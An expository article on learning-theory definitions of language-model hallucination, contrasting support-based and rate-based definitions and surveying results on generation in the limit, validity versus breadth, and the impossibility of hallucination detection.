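# Defining hallucination by what a language model can say and what is true: why the definition is contested

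## The model's possible outputs, the truths, and two ways they can differ

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that sounds plausible but is false, such as a citation of an article that does not exist. The term applies mainly to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large collections of text to produce new text. Some researchers call any plausible falsehood a hallucination, while others reserve the word for output that departs from a particular document, such as a summary with claims that its source lacks. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) remarked that there was no clear agreement on what counts as a hallucination. They worked instead with an idealised world in which every statement is clearly either a fact or not.

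Learning theorists, who study mathematically what a program can learn from examples, often define hallucination using only two sets: the strings that a model can produce and the strings that are true. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if it can produce at least one string that is not true. The definition is short and exact, which makes it useful for proving theorems. But it is easy to state backwards, and it ignores how often the model produces a false string. An example with ten strings shows both problems.

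### Support, truth set and hallucination rate

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, each given the tokens before it. For example, if the three tokens of a short sentence have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, and the end marker is then certain, the sentence has probability 0.2. Whatever its internal design, a language model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over strings, which is how Kalai and Vempala define it. The probability that the model p produces the string x is written p(x), and these probabilities add up to 1 over all strings.

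The *support* of the model is the set of strings with probability above zero:

supp(p) = {x : p(x) > 0}

A string that comes up once in a billion draws belongs to the support just as much as one that comes up half the time.

The *truth set*, K, is the set of strings that count as true or valid. The letter comes from formal language theory, where a "language" is any set of strings and K is the unknown language that a program has to learn. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) treats K as the facts of the world and everything outside K as a hallucination, with no third category. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) sets aside real statements that are neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate. In that paper, a model whose set of outputs is G hallucinates with respect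 to K when G ⊄ K, that is, when G contains something outside K. Replacing G with the model's support gives the *support definition*: a model hallucinates if and only if supp(p) ⊄ K.

A different quantity is the *hallucination rate*, which Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, define as the probability that a string drawn from the model lies outside the set of facts:

rate(p) = the sum of p(x) over all strings x outside K

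No term in that sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A model therefore hallucinates under the support definition exactly when its hallucination rate is above zero. The definition depends only on whether the rate is zero, not on how high it is.

### The two inclusions

The support can differ from the truth set in two ways. A model has *validity*, which many papers call consistency, if everything it can produce is true, i.e. supp(p) ⊆ K. It has *breadth* if it can produce every truth, i.e. K ⊆ supp(p). A failure of validity is a hallucination, and a failure of breadth is *mode collapse*, a term from earlier work on generative models, some of which learned to produce only a few kinds of output.

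*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) brought validity and breadth together in a theory of how an algorithm might learn from examples alone to produce new strings of an unknown language. Because the strings have to be new, Kalavasis and colleagues compare the support with K minus the training examples. Under this comparison, a model that repeats its training data fails at the task, although it does not hallucinate. The examples below have no training data, so they compare the support with K itself.

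Breadth also comes in degrees. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, measure it as a density, roughly the fraction of the truths the generator covers. They require substantial coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language, so a generator that covered most of a language but almost nothing on one large topic would fail their test.

Either inclusion is easy to achieve on its own, but achieving both is difficult. Kalavasis and colleagues imagine a model whose only output is "I am a language model". This model achieves validity, since it never hallucinates, but it is useless. A model can achieve breadth by including every string in its support, even falsehoods.

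### Four models and ten strings

Of the ten strings "0 is prime", "1 is prime", and so on up to "9 is prime", four are true (those for 2, 3, 5 and 7) and six are false. The four models in this example can produce only strings from this list.

| Model | What it produces | Hallucinates (support definition)? | Hallucination rate | Truths omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "2 is prime" every time | No | 0% | 3 of 4 |
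| B | Each truth 24.75% of the time, "9 is prime" 1% | Yes | 1% | None |
| C | "2 is prime" 10% of the time, "9 is prime" 90% | Yes | 90% | 3 of 4 |
| D | Each truth 25% of the time | No | 0% | None |

Model D is the ideal, with a support equal to K. Model A is valid but narrow. Models B and C both hallucinate, and the support definition does not distinguish them because their supports contain the same single falsehood. Yet a hundred strings drawn from B would contain one falsehood on average, compared with ninety for C.

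Counting the falsehoods in the support would not fix this. A model could produce "2 is prime" 99.4% of the time and each of the six falsehoods 0.1% of the time. Six of the seven strings in its support would be false, but its hallucination rate would be only 0.6%, lower than B's. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, point out that an algorithm that emits one string after another can also err rarely while a large fraction of its distinct outputs are false, if it repeats correct strings more often than incorrect ones.

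When there are infinitely many strings, the support can contain infinitely many falsehoods whose total probability is as small as we like. For example, if the nth string in a list has probability 1/2ⁿ and only the first twenty strings are true, the false ones have a total probability of 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on a similar fact about inputs, that a model may fail on infinitely many of them even though the chance of meeting one is tiny.

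Two standard measures of the difference between distributions make the contrast between support and probability precise. Let q be the distribution that gives each of the four truths 25%, the same as model D. The first measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over strings drawn from q. It is infinite if q can produce a string to which p gives probability zero, so it is infinite for A and C, which omit truths. Kalavasis and colleagues relate both of their definitions to this measure. The second measure, KL(p‖q), swaps the two distributions and is infinite for B and C, which can produce a falsehood. It is infinite whether the probability of a falsehood is 1% or a billionth of a percent.

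The other measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of strings. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) uses it as the standard of success. The distance from q is 0.75 for A, 0.01 for B, 0.90 for C and zero for D. By this standard B is nearly perfect and much better than A, even though A never produces anything false.

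The same paper defines a hallucination rate by probability but defines breadth by support, as the share of the truths that the model can produce at all, however rarely. A model that produced "2 is prime" 99.7% of the time and each of the other three truths 0.1% of the time would therefore have full breadth, although most users would only ever see that one sentence. If checking only whether a sentence is in the support is too crude a test for hallucination, it is also too crude for breadth.

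### Stating the definition backwards

If someone says that a model hallucinates when there are truths not included in its support, they are describing the failure of breadth, K ⊄ supp(p). This wording sounds close to the support definition because both mention the same two sets and a failure of one to include the other.

Read literally, the reversed wording gives the wrong answer for A and B. Model A would hallucinate because three truths are missing from its support, although every string it produces is true. Model B would not hallucinate, because no truth is missing, although one string in a hundred is false. The two wordings agree about C and D, which may help explain why the mistake persists. But even for C the agreement is accidental. If its false string, "9 is prime", were replaced with the true string "3 is prime", C would produce nothing false, yet it would still hallucinate under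 the reversed wording because "5 is prime" and "7 is prime" would be missing.

Worse, a model could avoid hallucinating under the reversed wording by drawing uniformly from all ten strings. It would omit no truth, but six in ten of its outputs would be false.

Specialists can also misstate the direction of the trade-off. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe how their algorithm keeps shrinking its range of outputs so that they stay inside K, and call this "sacrificing validity for breadth", when it actually gives up breadth to secure validity. The rest of their sentence makes their meaning clear. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, avoid this confusion by measuring the two failures separately. They measure hallucination by the size of supp(p)∖K, the set of strings that the model can produce and that are not true. They measure lack of breadth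 by the size of K∖supp(p), the set of truths that the model cannot produce. One, both or neither of these sets may be empty.

### When missing truths do force an error

The reasonable idea behind the reversed wording is that a model unable to produce the truth will make something up. This is correct in one setting, which involves asking the model a question. So far the models have produced strings unprompted. In practice a user supplies a *prompt*, and the model has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt.

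*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides the plausible responses to a prompt c into a valid set V_c and an erroneous set E_c. For factual questions, V_c contains the correct answer and the *abstention* "I don't know". The probabilities of the responses add up to 1, so the model has to produce one of them. If every response in V_c has probability 0, the model can only answer that prompt with a response from E_c, which is wrong.

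The prompt "Which number between 7 and 11 is prime?" has no correct numerical answer, because 8, 9 and 10 are not prime. "None of them" or "I don't know" would be a valid response, but a model that can only produce "8", "9" or "10" will err every time. Kalai and Vempala give another example, a prompt that begins a list of the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami". They note that it may have no factual completion, and that a model is unlikely to interrupt the list with a statement that it doesn't know the names if its training data contain no such retractions.

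If V_c were empty, no model could avoid error, as Suzuki and colleagues observe, but they think this need not happen if one allows enough kinds of answer. Their example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer, but one can correctly answer that those axioms don't settle it.

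A model is certain to err only if it can produce none of the valid responses, including abstentions. This is a much stronger condition than the reversed wording suggests. When the prompt is "Name a prime number below 10", a model that always answers "2" omits the other three correct answers but never errs. A model that can only say "I don't know" gives none of the four correct answers, and it never errs either.

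The condition is not necessary for error either. Suppose the model answers the prompt about numbers between 7 and 11 with "None of them" 60% of the time and "9" the other 40%. Its support contains a valid response, but the model is still wrong 40% of the time. The same can happen without a prompt, since Model B can produce every truth and still hallucinates. An error is possible whenever the support contains a wrong response, even if it also contains valid ones.

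### Who uses the support definition, and why others object

The definition suits the line of theory that Kleinberg and Mullainathan began, where the central question is whether an algorithm, after enough examples, will produce nothing outside K. Kleinberg and Wei stress that this framework puts no probability distribution on the strings or on the order in which the examples arrive. It is therefore more natural to ask whether the outputs lie inside K than how probable a falsehood is. Karbasi and colleagues also defend the sharp line between true and false. They want to prove that certain tasks are impossible, and a task that is impossible even when every statement is clearly true or false is presumably no easier in the real world. That argument seems right for impossibility results, but it gives much less reason to use the definition to describe what goes wrong in a chatbot.

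The most common complaint is that the support definition ignores frequency. Kalai and Vempala note that language models commonly give every string some positive probability, and any model that does so hallucinates under this definition. They conclude that one has to measure the hallucination rate.

Other researchers object that the definition leaves out the prompt. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines a hallucination as a response outside the set of acceptable answers to a given query. The difference matters because a true sentence can be a wrong answer. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" belongs to K but doesn't answer a question about the capital of Canada.

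A third disagreement is about whether an error's cause determines if it is a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that a hallucination is an inaccuracy in the model's internal picture of the world that becomes visible in its output. It distinguishes hallucinations from errors that can occur even when that picture is correct. Under the support definition, the cause of a false string does not matter. Yet Kalavasis and colleagues, who use that definition, say in a footnote that a miscalculation such as "1+1 = 3" is not a hallucination, and neither is a falsehood the model learned from errors in its training data. If the truth set consists of facts about the world, both kinds of string lie outside it, so their formal definition counts as hallucinations some errors that their footnote excludes.

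## Learning to generate from an unknown language

Whether that mismatch matters depends on why Kalavasis and colleagues needed a formal definition. In the examples so far, the truth set was a short list that anyone could check a model's outputs against. A program that learns from text has only examples of true strings and must produce new ones without knowing the full truth set. Learning theorists have studied versions of this problem since the 1960s, and the theorems that use the support definition grew out of that work.

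### Gold's game and Angluin's condition

Mark Gold (1967) described the problem as a game between an algorithm and an adversary, an imaginary opponent. Both are given a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The list can be infinite, but it must be *countable*, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary secretly picks one of these languages as K and shows its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every string in K must eventually appear. After each string, the algorithm guesses which language on the list is K.

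The algorithm *identifies K in the limit* if all its guesses are correct from some finite time on. It gets no feedback, so it cannot determine whether that time has come. It can check whether a string belongs to a given language such as L₇, but not whether the string belongs to K, because it isn't given K's number. Its input contains only strings from K, never false strings labeled as false.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. The algorithm can guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears, then switch permanently to "all strings". This works in the limit whichever language is K. But no fixed number of examples is enough to be sure, because the adversary could show a million strings of even length before the first odd one.

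Gold proved that identification is possible for every finite list but fails for some simple infinite ones. It fails, for example, for the following collection of sets of integers. For each n = 0, 1, 2, ..., the set Lₙ contains all integers from −n upwards, so L₂ = {−2, −1, 0, 1, ...}. The collection also includes ℤ, the set of all integers. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses a slightly larger version of this collection. The example can be connected with truth by reading the integer x as the sentence "The river flowed in year x". The river either has always flowed or began to flow in some unknown year no later than year 0, and in both cases it never stops. The algorithm sees only years in which the river flowed.

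Dana Angluin (1980) worked out exactly which lists allow identification. Every language L on the list must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings from L that no smaller language inside L on the list fully contains. Once the tell-tale of L has appeared among the examples, the algorithm can guess L without the risk that K is some smaller language inside it. Angluin's full condition also requires a procedure that lists the tell-tale strings.

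That risk matters because true examples never refute a guess that is too large. If K is L₂ and the algorithm guesses ℤ, every example it receives will fit the guess.

In the integer collection, {−2} is a tell-tale for L₂, since every language in the collection that contains −2 also contains every integer above it. But ℤ has no tell-tale. Any finite set of integers has a smallest member, so some Lₙ contains the whole set, and that Lₙ is a proper subset of ℤ. The collection therefore fails Angluin's condition, but only because it includes ℤ. Without ℤ, the algorithm could guess the language that begins at the smallest integer shown so far, or L₀ if no negative integer has appeared. The guess would be right once the smallest member of K had appeared.

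Most interesting infinite lists also fail the condition, including the list of all regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, and is far simpler than any human language.

### From naming the language to producing its strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the goal. After each example, the algorithm has to output a string instead of naming K. It *generates from K in the limit* if, from some finite time on, every output belongs to K and is not among the examples shown so far. They require every language on the list to be infinite, since otherwise the algorithm could run out of new strings. Their main theorem is that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list, every K on it and every order of examples.

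This is surprising given how rarely identification is possible, but one of their examples makes it less so. Suppose the candidates are all the infinite arithmetic progressions of integers, some running in one direction and some in both. After seeing 4 and 7, the algorithm cannot determine whether the step is 3 or 1, or whether the progression extends downwards forever. It can still safely output 10, 13, 16 and so on, because every candidate that contains 4 and 7 also contains these numbers.

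In general, though, the remaining candidates may share no new string. The algorithm can't solve this by going down the list and generating from each language until an example contradicts it. Large guesses are dangerous here for the same reason as in Gold's game. If ℤ comes first on the list and K is L₂, no example ever contradicts ℤ, so the algorithm never moves on and can keep producing falsehoods such as −50.

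Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this with what they call *critical* languages. A language is critical at a given time if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them. K becomes critical after finitely many examples and stays so, because only finitely many languages come before it and each one that lacks some string of K drops out when that string appears. From then on, every critical language further down the list lies inside K. At step t, the algorithm therefore looks at the first t languages and outputs a new string from the last critical one.

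Suppose the list runs ℤ, L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, and K is L₂. At step 1 the algorithm considers only ℤ, so it may output a false integer. By step 4 it also considers L₀, L₁ and L₂. From then on, the last critical language is the one that begins at the smallest integer shown so far, or L₀ if no negative integer has appeared. That language lies inside L₂, so every output from step 4 on is true, even though the algorithm never identifies K as L₂.

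The number of examples the algorithm needs depends on their order, and an adversary can make that number arbitrarily large. Charikar and Pabbaraju found a different algorithm for which a fixed number of distinct examples is enough, in any order, although that number still depends on K and the list.

Neither algorithm has to produce more than one new string at a time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether an algorithm could avoid the steady loss of breadth they noticed in their own.

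### Error and breadth for a trained model

To answer that question, Kalavasis and colleagues moved from the game to a setting closer to machine learning. The training set S consists of n independent random draws from a probability distribution whose support is exactly K. The algorithm turns S into a model G. The *generation error* is

error = Pr[supp(G) ⊄ K∖S]

where K∖S is the set of truths outside the training set. Repeating a training string therefore counts as an error, though not as a hallucination. Otherwise a program that memorised one example and repeated it forever would have a perfect score.

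This probability is taken over the random choice of the training set, so it differs from the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model's outputs are wrong. If 5% of training sets lead to a model that can produce at least one falsehood or repetition, the error is 5%, whether those models produce such strings half the time or once in a billion draws.

An algorithm is *consistent* if this error tends to zero as n grows, for every K on the list and every distribution with support K. It achieves breadth if the reverse inclusion holds with a probability that tends to one:

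Pr[supp(G) ⊇ K∖S] → 1

An algorithm with both properties produces models whose support is exactly K∖S, with a probability that tends to one.

For such an algorithm, the ban on repetition makes no real difference. To turn a model with support K∖S into one with support K, one can toss a coin before each output and, on heads, repeat a random training string instead. To turn a model with support K into one with support K∖S, one can discard any output that is in the training set and draw again.

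If an algorithm only has to be consistent, its error can fall exponentially with the number of examples. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for every countable collection of languages, some algorithm has an error of at most C·e^(−cn) after n examples, where C and c are positive constants. The bound halves each time a certain fixed number of examples is added. However, the constants depend on the unknown distribution, so nobody can use the bound to work out in advance how many examples will be enough.

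### How an adversary defeats exact matching

The integer collection shows why requiring breadth makes the problem much harder. The table compares three simple generators in Gold's game, where S is the set of examples shown so far. Each generator has a set of possible outputs at every step.

| Possible outputs at each step | If K = L₅ | If K = ℤ |
|---|---|---|
| All unseen positive integers | Valid, but omits any unseen integers from −5 to 0 | Valid, but omits every unseen negative integer |
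| All unseen integers | Can output −6, −7 and so on, which are false | Valid, with full breadth |
| All unseen integers above the smallest example | Valid, with full breadth once −5 has appeared | Valid, but always omits infinitely many truths |

The generator in the first row never errs, because every language in the collection contains all the positive integers. But it can never output a negative integer, even one that is in the language. In the river example, it can list any number of later years but no year before year 1. The generator in the last row adapts to the examples, and it succeeds for every Lₙ and fails only for ℤ.

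A more sophisticated generator can't succeed for all the languages either. Suppose someone claims to have a generator whose set of possible outputs eventually equals K∖S for every language K in the collection. The adversary can proceed as follows.

1. Show 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this went on forever, it would be a complete listing of L₀, for which every negative integer is false. A successful generator must therefore reach a time when it can output no negative integer. Wait for that time.
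2. Show −1, then carry on with the next positive integers. If this went on forever, it would be a complete listing of L₁. The generator must therefore reach a time when it can output nothing below −1. Wait for that time.
3. Show −2, carry on with the next positive integers, and wait until the generator can output nothing below −2. Continue in the same way with −3, −4 and so on, showing at least one new positive integer in each stage.

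If one of these stages never ends, the examples form a complete listing of some Lₙ, but the generator can output a false integer at every step of that stage, so it fails on validity.

If every stage ends, each integer eventually appears, so the examples form a complete listing of ℤ. But at the end of each stage, the generator cannot output any integer below some −n, although all of those integers belong to the target language. This happens infinitely many times, so the generator never reaches a point after which it always has full breadth.

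If the algorithm is deterministic, the adversary does not need to change K during the game. It can work out the algorithm's responses in advance, see which of the two cases applies, and choose K before the game starts. Charikar and Pabbaraju also rule out any randomised algorithm that is guaranteed to succeed with probability above one half.

The argument also rules out a weaker goal that permits finitely many omissions, because the generator omits infinitely many truths at the end of each stage. Charikar and Pabbaraju use this fact in their version, where the generator may make finitely many errors after the examples stop and gets credit for everything it has already output. It has output only finitely many strings by then, so the credit can't make up for infinitely many omissions.

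### The general trade-off and its conditions

Kalavasis and colleagues had already proved that no generating algorithm can achieve both consistency and breadth on a countable collection of languages that does not allow identification in the limit, provided that the models it produces meet one technical condition. This holds however slowly the algorithm's error is allowed to fall. If the collection does allow identification, some algorithm achieves both.

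The technical condition is that membership in the support must be *decidable*, meaning that some procedure takes a description of the model and a string, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the model can produce that string. Ordinary language models satisfy this condition because one can run the model along the string token by token and check whether any token has probability zero. The condition can fail for more unusual programs, such as one that outputs a certain string only if some other computation eventually stops. The theorem requires only that such a procedure exist, not that the people who train the model have it.

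This condition explains why breadth is as hard as identification. Suppose an algorithm produced a model whose support was exactly K∖S. One could then label any string as true if it was in the support or the training set, and false otherwise. With such labels for every string, one can identify K in any countable collection. This would contradict the assumption that the collection does not allow identification.

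That left open whether the impossibility also holds for generators without a decidable support. Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that it does for the integer collection. Their adversary's strategy never tests the support with a program, so it works against every generator. But their result covers only that collection, whereas the original theorem covered all collections that don't allow identification.

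In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues removed both limits. They proved that for any countable collection, with no assumptions about the generator, validity and exact breadth are possible together if and only if the collection allows identification. The proof generalises the adversary's strategy from the integers to any collection that fails Angluin's condition.

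They also asked how much easier the task becomes if a valid generator may omit finitely many truths, which they call *approximate breadth*. It becomes only a little easier. For example, the collection made up of ℤ and every set formed by removing a single integer from ℤ does not allow identification, because no finite number of examples can establish that nothing is missing. But approximate breadth is possible if, at step t, the generator can output any unseen integer farther than t from zero, and nothing else. Once t is large enough to exclude the missing integer, every possible output is true, and the generator omits only finitely many truths at each step.

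The drawback is that the generator's support keeps changing forever. Kalavasis and colleagues call a generator *stable* if its support eventually stops changing, as one would expect of a model once training ends. Stable generators can achieve approximate breadth only where identification is possible. Even without the stability requirement, approximate breadth is impossible for the regular languages.

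These results rule out near-complete coverage but still allow useful coverage. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, gave an algorithm that stops making errors and still covers a fixed positive share of K, while Panigrahi and colleagues study generators that keep making errors at a limited rate. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves point to experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT models on artificial grammars, and take the results as a sign that real models can balance validity and breadth if neither has to be perfect.

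### Why labelled falsehoods help

The adversary wins because it can always pretend for a while that K is smaller than it is. If it shows 0, 1, 2 and so on, the examples suggest L₀ without ruling out any larger language. Gold also considered a version in which the adversary must go through all strings, true and false, and label each one correctly. Identification is then possible for every countable collection.

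The algorithm always guesses the first language on the list that agrees with every label so far. Any earlier language that differs from K does so on at least one string, and the algorithm rules that language out permanently once that string appears with its label. After finitely many steps, K is the first language remaining on the list. The algorithm can then achieve exact breadth by generating every unseen string of K.

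On the integers, a complete labelled listing for L₀ must at some point label −1 false. The generator doesn't have to commit to L₀ until the adversary has done this, and after that the adversary can't move on to L₁, where −1 is true. The same holds at every later stage. If K is ℤ, the first negative integer shown is labelled true, which rules out L₀, and the labels eventually rule out every other Lₙ too. ℤ is first on the list, so the algorithm guesses ℤ from the start and keeps that guess. If K is L₅ instead, it drops ℤ when an integer below −5 appears labelled false.

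Kalavasis and colleagues connect this with the stage of training after the initial learning from text, when developers use people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. They argue that this feedback, which includes negative examples, may be crucial for reducing hallucination without losing breadth. Charikar and Pabbaraju study a related version in which the algorithm can choose a string at each step and be told whether it belongs to K.

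The comparison supports the idea that negative examples carry information that true text lacks. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that feedback will work in practice, because it assumes that every string eventually gets a label and that every label is correct. Human raters judge a tiny fraction of possible outputs, and they sometimes approve of falsehoods. Even perfect labels on −1 to −1,000 would not distinguish L₁₀₀₀ from ℤ.

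### What the definition makes possible

These arguments are not specific to neural networks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make no assumptions about how the algorithm works. The first theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers every system that produces text token by token, including one that calls a code interpreter or another model. Their later theorem covers every generator. A developer therefore can't avoid the trade-off by changing the architecture. Different information can help, such as labelled falsehoods or prior knowledge that shortens the list of candidates. In the integer example, knowing that the river had not always flowed would be enough.

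The definition's second benefit is that it separates falsehoods from omissions. Because it states the two inclusions separately, one can prove that validity is achievable in general but that validity and breadth together are not. A single score for overall quality would not show this difference.

The generator that outputs only unseen positive integers has a hallucination rate of zero whichever language in the collection is K, which shows that validity is weak evidence of what a model has learned. Kalavasis and colleagues generalise this in their follow-up paper, showing that if a collection fails Angluin's condition, no algorithm can guarantee that its hallucination rate will eventually be strictly lower when measured against K than against every other candidate.

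### The footnote and the idealised model

These benefits depend on the definition being very simple, but that simplicity brings it into conflict with a footnote in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that excludes miscalculations and falsehoods learned from training data. Kalavasis and colleagues give "The Earth is flat" as an example of a learned falsehood, and reserve the term hallucination for plausible but false text "with unclear origin", such as a wrong birth date for Barack Obama. Their formal model makes no such exceptions for strings outside K.

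Changing what K stands for would not fully reconcile the two. If K is whatever the training data come from, rather than the facts of the world, then a falsehood that appears in the data belongs to K. Repeating it would be an error under the paper's definition, because it is a training string, but not a hallucination, as the footnote requires. But a model could then have perfect validity while generating the claim that the Earth is flat. This reading also doesn't resolve the case of "1+1 = 3", which lies outside K unless the data happen to include it.

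More fundamentally, the footnote depends on where a string came from, which the formal definition doesn't include. Two models could assign the same probability to every string even though one learned a falsehood from a web page and the other made it up. Their supports would be identical, so the support definition would treat them alike. It also doesn't require a falsehood to be plausible, since a false birth date and a random run of letters both lie outside K.

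The best reply is that the model idealises on purpose. In the theorems every training example is true, the amount of data can grow without limit, and Kalavasis and colleagues place no restriction on computing time. An algorithm's errors therefore can't be blamed on bad data or on too little time to do arithmetic correctly. If a model with breadth still has to produce falsehoods, the cause must be that true examples alone don't determine which other statements are true. That is much closer to what the footnote calls a hallucination. On this reading, the footnote explains which practical sources of error the theorem excludes, and Kalavasis and colleagues can fairly stress that perfect validity and breadth are incompatible even in what they call "a very idealized framework".

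This seems to defend the theorem well, but the definition less well. The formal model allows an algorithm to output "1+1 = 3" because of a bug, and that output would still count as a hallucination. The conflict matters in practice outside the idealised setting. If a real chatbot repeats a falsehood from its training data, it hallucinates under the support definition but not according to the footnote. Even a complete list of its possible outputs and of all truths would not settle which verdict to accept.

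Idealisation is also less helpful for positive results, because an algorithm that succeeds when every example is true may fail when some are false. Researchers have therefore begun to relax this assumption. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) traces this work to Raman and Raman, who allowed a finite number of false strings among the examples without telling the generator how many there were. It also notes that generation remains possible for every countable collection when infinitely many true strings are missing from the examples. Once the examples can include false strings, we can no longer treat the training data and the truth as the same thing. The target is still K, so a generator that kept repeating a false example would fail, even though the error came from its data.

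## Detecting hallucination in a model as a whole

The algorithms described so far had to produce true strings themselves. Karbasi and colleagues instead study hallucination detectors, algorithms that are given an existing model and must decide whether it can produce anything false.

They use Gold's game with one addition. There is still a countable list of candidate languages, one of which is the truth set K, but there is also a fixed set G of everything the model can produce. The adversary shows the strings of K one at a time, and after each string the detector judges whether G ⊆ K. The detector can check whether a given string is in G but, as before, not whether it is in K. It succeeds if its judgments are all correct from some finite time on.

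Karbasi and colleagues proved that a countable collection allows detection for every K in it and every G if and only if it allows identification. Most interesting infinite collections don't allow identification, so they don't allow detection either.

### Why detection is as hard as identification

One half of the proof is easy. If an algorithm can identify K, a detector can use its guesses to check the model. At step t, the detector goes through the first t strings in a fixed list of all strings. If any of them is in G but not in the algorithm's currently guessed language, the detector reports that the model hallucinates. Otherwise, it reports that the model doesn't.

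Once the guess has settled on K, a valid model passes this check every time. A model that hallucinates can produce some false string, say the 5,000th in the list. The check finds that string at every step from step 5,000 on, or from whenever the guess settles if that is later.

The other half is more surprising. A detector only answers yes or no, while identification means picking one language out of a possibly infinite list. The trick is to run the detector on the candidate languages themselves, as if each were the output set of some model. At step t, the algorithm looks at the first t candidates and guesses the first one that passes two tests:

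1. The candidate contains every example shown so far.
2. The detector's current verdict is that a model with exactly this output set would not hallucinate.

A candidate that lacks some string of K fails the first test once that string appears. A candidate that contains all of K and something more eventually fails the second test every time, because a model that produced the candidate's strings would produce falsehoods. K eventually passes both tests every time. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, so after finitely many steps the tests have ruled them all out, and the algorithm guesses K from then on.

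A working detector would rule out the guesses that are too large, which true examples alone can't do. So no such detector can exist where identification is impossible.

### A single model that defeats every detector

The theorem is about detectors that must work for every G, but a single model is enough to cause the difficulty in the integer collection, which contains ℤ and the sets Lₙ of all integers from −n upwards.

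Suppose G is ℤ, so that in the river example the model can produce the sentence "The river flowed in year x" for every year x. If K is ℤ, the model has both validity and full breadth. If K is any Lₙ, the model hallucinates. Even with complete information about G, the detector may be unable to determine whether K is ℤ or some Lₙ.

The adversary can use the same strategy as against generators with full breadth, but moves on to the next negative integer whenever the detector's verdict is "hallucinates". If the detector permanently stops giving that verdict at some point, it is wrong forever about some Lₙ. If it never stops, the examples list all of ℤ, and the detector gives the wrong verdict on a perfect model infinitely many times.

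Many other models are easy to judge with the same collection of languages. Suppose the earliest year in a model's output set G is −300. Every language in the collection that contains −300 also contains every later year, so the detector can output "hallucinates" until −300 appears among the examples and "does not hallucinate" afterwards. The problem arises only if G contains infinitely many negative integers.

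Detection can also be possible when the list is infinite and contains a largest language that no example contradicts. Let the candidates be the positive multiples of 1, the positive multiples of 2, and so on. Every example fits the multiples of 1, but the smallest member of K identifies K, so this collection allows detection. If G is the set of all positive integers, the detector only has to wait for the number 1. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) extends an identifiable example of this kind to all arithmetic progressions of positive integers.

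### Judging one string instead of the whole set

Detection becomes possible if the detector only has to classify one fixed string. It can label the string false until the string appears among the examples, and true from then on. This label is always correct for a false string, which never appears, and becomes correct for a true string once it appears, which happens after finitely many steps. The method works for every collection, including those that don't allow identification, and doesn't require the list of candidates.

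In practice the rule is useless. It amounts to looking the string up in the examples, so it labels every new truth false, even though the generators in this theory are meant to produce new truths. Success in the limit allows any number of mistakes before some finite time, but here those mistakes are the only cases where anyone would want help.

The same rule works for any finite set of strings, since the detector can wait until all the true ones have appeared. It fails for infinite sets. Each true string still appears by some finite time, but there may be no time by which all of them have appeared, so the detector may always have to decide about infinitely many strings it hasn't seen.

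The theorem does not strictly apply to real chatbots, because they have a maximum output length. With a finite number of tokens and a maximum length, a model has finitely many possible outputs, so detection in the limit is possible. Detection is still impractical, because 100,000 different tokens can form 10¹⁰⁰ strings of just twenty tokens, and no one could wait for all the true ones to appear.

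Judging the whole set also means that a model counts as hallucinating if it can produce even one false string, however rare. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a more relaxed task for future work, in which the detector only has to determine whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. Panigrahi and colleagues found that a similar tolerance helps generators. For some uncountable collections of languages, no algorithm can generate with only finitely many errors, but an algorithm can generate if its errors may continue forever at a rate that falls to zero.

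### Labelled falsehoods and certificates

Karbasi and colleagues also proved that detection is possible for every countable collection in Gold's version of the game with strings labelled true or false. The verdict is "hallucinates" if some string labelled false belongs to G, and "does not hallucinate" otherwise.

If G is ℤ and K is L₅, for example, the verdict is "does not hallucinate" until an integer below −5 appears with the label "false", and "hallucinates" from then on. The detector never wrongly reports a hallucination, because it reports one only after seeing a false string. However, a verdict of "does not hallucinate" is always provisional, since the next label might reveal a falsehood.

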